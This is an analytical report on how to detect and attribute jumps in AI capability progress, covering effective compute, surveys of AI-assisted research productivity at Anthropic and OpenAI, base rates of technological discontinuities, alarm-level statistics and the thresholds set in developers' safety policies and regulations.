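Analysts can compare how much compute and methods contributed to a jump by converting both into effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this as the factor by which a team using the older model's algorithms would have had to increase its compute to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold and the two causes contributed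 equally.

Outsiders can test the effect of answer budgets because developers sell the same model with several different budgets. OpenAI offers one setting for GPT-5.6 that gives the model more time to reason and another that runs four agents in parallel. On all three benchmarks that OpenAI charted, parallel agents reached stronger results in less time.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its Claude models got better at controlling robots through more general scaling, not through a concerted effort to improve that skill. This is evidence against narrow training as the cause, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for what it trained on.

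AI assistance differs from the other five causes because it works through them. If an AI model discovers a better training method, an ablation will show that the method caused the jump, but no test of the finished model can show whether an AI or a person found it. Analysts therefore need evidence about the research itself, such as interviews, dates, and trials in which people work with and without AI. These trials are getting harder to run. METR (2026) considers the data from its newer trial unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if they had to work without AI. As a result, the trial probably underestimates how much AI speeds developers up.

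### The acceleration of 2024

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, combined three changes. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason, it worked through problems at length before answering, and it therefore used far more tokens per answer. Epoch AI's best forecasts treat reasoning models separately from other models, which favours September 2024 as the date of the break. But when analysts fit two connected lines to METR's time horizons, the lines usually meet in early 2024. When they refit the lines without a random fifth of the models, the meeting point falls between the start of 2023 and May 2024 in 90% of refits.

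Part of this conflict may arise because the fitted lines have to meet, so they cannot represent a sudden jump in level. On the ECI, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models in mid-September 2024, and it rose 7.8 points a year faster. If both lines are extended backwards, they cross 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. An analyst who requires the lines to meet could therefore date the break to early 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

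Long reasoning can't explain everything, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did about as well as o1-preview on METR's tasks. Its October 2024 version had a 50% horizon of 20 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for o1-preview. Something else had made Anthropic's models better at software.

| Explanation | When it began | Fit with the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | By 2022 | Too early for either date |
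| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | Developers haven't disclosed it | Could fit either date |
| Long reasoning before the answer | September 2024 | Fits September, too late for spring |
| Larger answer budgets | September 2024 | Fits September, too late for spring |
| AI assistance in research | 2025 | Too late for either date |

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is the best single candidate, and it would explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at software. But its starting date is secret, so it could be matched to almost any jump, which makes the match weak evidence. The effect of long reasoning is even harder to separate from that of larger token budgets, because longer reasoning uses more tokens. An evaluator could let an older model use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts, with a checker choosing the best. If the older model caught up,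 the budget would be the likelier cause.

A leap in pretraining compute probably doesn't explain the faster trend that followed. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes a researcher who worked on GPT-5 as saying that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute, but that the step to GPT-5 did not. METR still found GPT-5 somewhat above the trend.

Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that AI assistance came too late to cause the acceleration in the ECI, which began at least 18 months before AI coding tools were much use to researchers. The estimate relies on anecdotes, but the conclusion would change only if the tools became useful more than a year earlier than Popst thinks. Popst also suggests that the acceleration may be temporary, because developers were scaling up compute-intensive new methods from a very low base. If a developer used 1%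 of its compute for reinforcement learning and raised that amount tenfold each year, after two years reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the developer's whole original budget. From then on, that amount could grow little faster than total compute. Public scores don't show such a slowdown yet, since the best ECI score in late 2026 was still above Epoch AI's September trend.

### Anthropic's four reasons

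AI could have helped build Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's staff were already using capable coding agents when they developed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research counts only acceleration caused by AI, since hiring or extra compute can also speed up a company's progress. The model's system card gives four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

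1. The gains that Anthropic could identify came from human research. It interviewed the people involved, who had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time.
2. The slope looks backward. It reflects whatever help earlier models gave in building Mythos Preview, and says nothing yet about how much Mythos Preview will help with its successors.
3. Productivity doesn't convert one-for-one into progress, because promising ideas also need compute for testing at scale. Staff reported a productivity gain of about 4×, which Anthropic converts to less than 2× in overall progress.
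4. Early claims of major AI contributions shrank when Anthropic followed them up. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be the reliable execution of an approach that a person had specified.

Anthropic calls the first reason its most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. Outsiders also can't check the fourth reason, because Anthropic hasn't listed the claims. Anthropic mainly followed up on the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had reported.

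Anyone can examine the second reason, which is an argument, but it offers little reassurance on its own. Ryan Greenblatt objects that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, stronger ones should cause a larger one. The argument therefore holds only if the first reason is true.

Even if people made the advance, outsiders don't know what it was. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ calculations to train Mythos Preview, and notes that this roughly matches the industry's long-run compute trend. Anthropic could still have been using less compute than the trend predicts before then, in which case extra compute would explain part of the jump in its own series.

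### From productivity to progress

The third reason depends on a conversion that Anthropic hasn't published. Greenblatt offers one in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

Labour here means how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. The second line assumes that better algorithms produce two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the rest. If labour is 4 and compute for experiments stays the same, research speed is 4^0.55, or 2.1, and overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast.

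Both sides thus arrive at less than 2×, but they disagree about how close Anthropic was to a doubling. Greenblatt calculates that 5.3× productivity would be enough, while Anthropic estimates that it would take about 40×, roughly ten times the uplift it observed. The estimates differ because of the exponent on labour.

| Exponent on labour | Progress at 4× productivity | Progress at 1.55× productivity | Productivity needed for 2× progress |
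|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28× | 1.08× | 39× |
| 0.30 | 1.34× | 1.09× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.76× | 1.18× | 5.3× |
| 0.70 | 2.09× | 1.24× | 3.7× |

An exponent of 0.25 reproduces Anthropic's figure if the rest of Greenblatt's formula is right. Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with 0.7, a true 4× gain would pass the threshold.

But Greenblatt doubts the 4×. The 1.75× estimate assumes the survey is literally true. Greenblatt's own guess for labour was about 1.55×, which gives overall progress of about 1.2×. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, has a similar estimate. The estimate of overall progress therefore depends as much on the productivity figure as on the exponent.

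Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates productivity from code instead of opinions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps only with that half, a standard economic formula puts their total output at 8^0.5, or 2.8, times what it was. The result barely changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other, but it falls to around 2× if AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function. Kwa settles on about 2.5×.

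Kwa applies Greenblatt's exponent to the 2.8× figure and gets 1.77×. This result covers research speed alone, so its closeness to Greenblatt's 1.75× does not confirm that estimate. Including the third of progress that comes from larger training runs lowers Kwa's figure to about 1.5×.

Kwa's figures also allow a rough outside check on Anthropic's interviews. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic was finishing Mythos Preview. Under the same formulas, these correspond to overall speeds of about 1.2× and 1.4×. If the model took six months to develop, even a speed of 1.4× throughout would have added two and a half months of progress, half of the model's five-month lead. AI assistance could therefore explain some of the jump, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

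### What the surveys are worth

The 4× figure comes from an informal poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic later wrote that the true gain was probably somewhat lower. People judge their own speed poorly. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The wording of the question also matters. In a later METR survey (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

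In May 2026, METR criticised a different Anthropic survey, from the company's February Risk Report on Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. More broadly, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

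METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field supported it.

A survey in the Mythos Preview system card has the same weakness. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Even if Anthropic had chosen those 18 at random, the share of its staff who held that view could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%.

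### Signs of acceleration after Mythos Preview

By August 2026 Anthropic was less reassuring. According to Axios, its new Risk Report noted signs that models' ability to carry out automated research was accelerating. This judgement concerns what the models can do and doesn't measure how much faster the company's research went. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

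OpenAI reported that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. The figure covers tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warned that the mix of delegated tasks may have changed as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

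The mix of tasks can greatly affect the overall success rate, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 20% to 60%, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. If researchers start to delegate harder work, the success rate can instead understate how much the agents have improved. Giving old and new agents the same saved tasks would separate changes in the agents from changes in the mix of tasks.

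A higher success rate also doesn't show that research as a whole went faster. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments in 2026, but OpenAI notes that they also had significantly more compute available. Staff told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That rate is 17% higher, whereas task success doubled, but the two rates come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

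Success on well-defined tasks may not carry over to open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. They knew that AI had written them, which may have affected their judgement, and a sample of two is small. But the agents also left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, and they abandoned their most ambitious goals on the first day and never recovered.

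METR's investigation at Anthropic, published in November, gives the most direct estimate of AI's contribution. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Steady growth in compute was already part of the earlier trend, so compute could have raised the pace only by growing faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow.

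If both central estimates are right, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplied that pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. If the total were 3 times the old rate, AI's multiplier would be 2.5. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold already.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these responses as very weak evidence. Greenblatt's formula converts a 12× productivity gain into about 3× overall progress, while an exponent of 0.25 gives about 1.6×. METR's range includes both results, so its estimate doesn't settle the disagreement about the exponent.

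Outsiders can't settle the question from the published report either, because Anthropic redacted so much of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

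## Deciding what to do with an uncertain result

Developers and regulators often have to act before anyone knows whether a jump happened, let alone what caused it. They need to know how likely a jump is given the results, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### From a test result to a probability

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary releases. That doesn't mean an alarm is right 95% of the time. Suppose one release in ten is a true jump and the test catches 60% of jumps. In 1,000 releases, the results would be:

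| | True jump | Ordinary release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| No alarm | 40 | 855 | 895 |

If 10% of releases are jumps, an alarm is right 57% of the time, and the probability of a jump falls to 4.5% when there is no alarm. Alarms are less reliable when jumps are rarer. If only 2% of releases are jumps, an alarm from the same test is right about 20% of the time.

The 57% is an average over weak and strong alarms. The test's error rates correspond to a true jump of about 1.9 standard errors. If all true jumps are that large, a score that barely triggers the alarm, at 1.64 standard errors above the forecast, gives a 29% probability of a jump. A score 3 standard errors above the forecast gives 85%. Analysts should therefore report how far the score was from the forecast as well as whether it triggered the alarm.

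### Testing many benchmarks

Evaluators usually test a new model on many benchmarks, and false alarms add up across benchmarks as they do across checkpoints. With ten independent benchmarks, each tested at 5%, an ordinary release has a 40% chance of causing at least one false alarm. Testing each at 0.5% lowers that chance to 5%. But it also raises the alarm level to 2.58 standard errors, which reduces the chance of detecting a 1.9-standard-error jump on any one benchmark from 60% to 25%.

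Correcting for multiple tests rarely hides a jump if the model improves at everything. If it jumped by 1.9 standard errors on all ten benchmarks, at least one corrected test would detect the jump 94% of the time. Averaging the ten results works even better, because the jump would then be six standard errors of the average. But if the model jumped by the same amount on only one benchmark, averaging would shrink the jump to 0.6 standard errors. An average is therefore the better test of general ability, while each dangerous skill needs its own test, chosen in advance.

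Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method misses fewer jumps than the stricter correction because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The analyst sorts the ten p-values (the probabilities of results at least as extreme if nothing jumped) from smallest to largest and compares them in order with 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. If the smallest three are 0.004, 0.009 and 0.014, all three count as alarms, whereas the stricter correction accepts only the first. The method works well for choosing benchmarks for a second look, but is less suitable when a single false alarm would have serious consequences.

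Scores on real benchmarks are correlated. If the forecast underestimates a model's general ability, the model can exceed its predicted scores on all ten benchmarks at once, so ten alarms may be little better evidence than one.

### How often technologies have jumped

The calculation also needs a base rate, the share of releases that are true jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden advances in 38 technological trends, from ship sizes to chess programs.

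The group measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new record − last record)/old yearly rate − years since the last record

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, the old rate of progress was 2 units a year, and the new record is 800. The 200-unit advance equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the jump is 95 years. Researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend.

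They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts started from around ninety suggestions of abrupt change, some of which it found by searching for images of abrupt graphs. It therefore treats its rates as a loose upper bound.

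Here too, the size of a jump depended on the baseline. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed growth to accelerate. Thresholds also produced jumps. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly the whole distance. When they did so in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the record-holding liners.

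### Do those rates apply to AI models?

The study included two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition around the time of AlexNet, a neural network often credited with a breakthrough in 2012, but the baseline for that trend covered only two years.

The larger problem is that people now argue about jumps of a few months. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend, which is far too little to count in the AI Impacts study. The expected frequency of large jumps also depends heavily on whether the study's rate is per data point or per year. The frontier ECI series gained about 5.5 models a year, so at 1.4% per data point it would have a large jump about once in 13 years. At the study's average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, it would have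 one in a thousand years.

AI's own record is more relevant, but short. The 18 frontier models in the ECI series give 17 steps from one model to the next, and there is good evidence that one of those steps, in September 2024, was a break. That suggests a base rate of 6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 29%. Depending on where the base rate falls in that interval, an alarm from the test described above would be right between 2% and 83% of the time. Analysts should show how their conclusion changes with the base rate, because no single value has much support.

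Grace found that 15 of the study's 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. An analyst who finds a level shift should therefore consider that the slope may have changed too, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Jumps were also more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other measures (4.6 per trend compared with 0.7). By analogy, a benchmark of one skill may jump more often than a broad index.

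### Setting the alarm level

The best alarm level depends on how much worse it is to miss a jump than to act on a false alarm. The table uses the same test and base rate as before. It assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and a loss of 1, 4 or 20 to a missed jump.

| False-alarm rate | Missed jumps per 100 releases | False alarms per 100 releases | Total cost, miss = 1 | Total cost, miss = 4 | Total cost, miss = 20 |
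|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 | 0.9 | **7.6** | 27.5 | 134.0 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 4.5 | 8.5 | **20.5** | 84.5 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 23.8 | **47.1** |

The usual 5% level is the cheapest of the three only in the middle case. More generally, acting is worthwhile when

probability of a jump > cost of a false alarm/(cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a jump is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, doing nothing is justified only when the chance of a jump is below 1/21, or 4.8%. A release that passes the 5% test still has a 4.5% chance of being a jump, so doing nothing is only just justified.

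Evidence that is too weak to justify a drastic response can still justify a minor one. When early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use. A day's delay does little harm if the signs turn out to be wrong. Withholding a model from sale has much larger consequences, so it needs stronger evidence.

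The developer can also run a second test, which takes little effort. If its errors are independent of the first test's, two alarms in a row raise the probability of a jump to 94%. But only 36% of true jumps would trigger both alarms, so a developer who waits for two will miss most jumps. If both tests rely on the same bad forecast, using new questions in the second test won't correct it.

### When a test finds nothing

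The absence of an alarm is good evidence against a jump only if the test could have detected one. The smallest detectable jump is the size that a test would catch with a stated probability, usually 80%. In the earlier example with eight quarterly models, the forecast for the next model had a standard error of 1.9 points. The smallest detectable jump is

(2.45 + 0.91) × 1.9 = 6.4 points

where 2.45 sets the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.91 the 80% chance of detection, both from Student's t distribution. At 14 points a year, that is five and a half months of progress.

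To argue that no important jump occurred, an analyst should name the smallest jump that would matter and check whether the interval for the gap between the score and the forecast excludes it. Suppose the new model scores 1 point above the forecast and a jump of 3 points would matter. With a standard error of 1.9, the interval runs from −3.7 to 5.7 points, so the result is inconclusive. With a standard error of 0.5, it runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, which rules out a 3-point jump.

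In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5's skills at AI research were on the expected trendline, but this finding was weaker than it sounded. The model's AECI interval, 157.3 to 165.4, implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. Even with a perfect forecast, the smallest detectable jump would be about 5.8 points, the same size as Mythos Preview's lead in April. The true limit may be lower, because gaps between models are more certain than single scores.

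### What current rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has the most explicit rule about acceleration. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" that probably relates to automated research. The second condition has several parts:

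- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in general capabilities.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

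Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, doubling would require 81-fold growth in a year. A level shift like Mythos Preview's falls well short, because adding a five-month gain to a normal year gives only 17 months of progress in 12.

Anthropic has rewritten this condition several times. The April version clarified that the doubling applies to capabilities, not to researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). The July version excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

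Crossing the threshold doesn't normally oblige Anthropic to stop development. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, full logs of critical AI development and externally reviewed risk reports. It commits to delaying development as needed only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. Most of these measures would be useful even after a false alarm, which is a reason to set a low alarm level.

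Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it shows either an early sign or a late one. The early sign is that it works as a superhuman research scientist. The late sign is that it brings a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's alert thresholds also provide early warning.

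Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that a model is safe. The code's examples include a material change in capabilities through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. An analyst comparing two models would subtract the effect of new tools or a larger token budget, but under the code such changes can require an update because they affect what users can do. Signatories must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

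California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. None of these rules sets a false-alarm rate or a minimum size for a jump, so the developer decides how much evidence is enough.

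### Using past scores to judge future risk

A rule about acceleration should take effect before the resulting models arrive, but benchmark trends show only what earlier research achieved. If the slope in the eight-model example doubles just after the last model, new scores pull away from the old trend line by 1.17 points a month. A single score must be almost 7 points above that line for an 80% chance of detecting the change, which takes six months. If research advances take another three months to reach a tested model, the developer learns that research sped up nine months after it happened.

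Measurement error also makes results near a limit hard to act on. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's later estimate for AECI scores was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the error in that estimate follows a bell curve on a log scale, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is roughly 40% to 55%. A decision should therefore not depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

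On 9 November 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded, with uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic reported that the company had met it. Zinner notes that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. The two statements are compatible because a company's rate of progress can double without any single model standing out.

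Acting on expectations avoids the delay, but outsiders then have to trust the forecast. Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and it redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. A developer could reduce this problem by registering its forecasts with an outside reviewer and publishing them once they are no longer sensitive. It could also set an earlier alarm, for example at 1.5 times the old rate. Anthropic says in its policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

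### A standard for reporting a jump

Anyone who claims or denies a jump should report eight things. The right-hand column applies this standard to Mythos Preview's lead on the AECI.

| Item | What to report | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | What changed, and which date the analysis uses | Announced 7 April 2026, but Anthropic probably plotted it in mid-March |
| Scale | The measure, why it was chosen and how many others were tried | AECI, a general index that may not reflect hacking skill |
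| Baseline | Which earlier models, over which period | Eight successive best Claude models up to Opus 4.6 |
| Forecast | The expected score, and whether it was registered in advance | 5.8 points below the actual score, calculated after the event |
| Interval | The prediction interval and the smallest detectable jump | Not published; about ±5 to ±6 points under plausible assumptions |
| Test changes | Every change to the test set-up, with bridge runs | Anthropic adds benchmarks and refits the scale for each system card |
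| Later models | Whether they stayed above the old trend | Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did; Opus 4.7 was close to the old line |
| Rival causes | Other explanations and the evidence for each | Size, compute, methods and AI assistance; Anthropic credits human research but withheld the details |

The forecast's missing interval is the most serious gap in this case. A lead of 5.8 points over the forecast would be overwhelming evidence of a jump if the forecast's standard error were 1 point, but weak evidence if it were 3. Readers can estimate that error themselves when a developer publishes its earlier scores and their dates.
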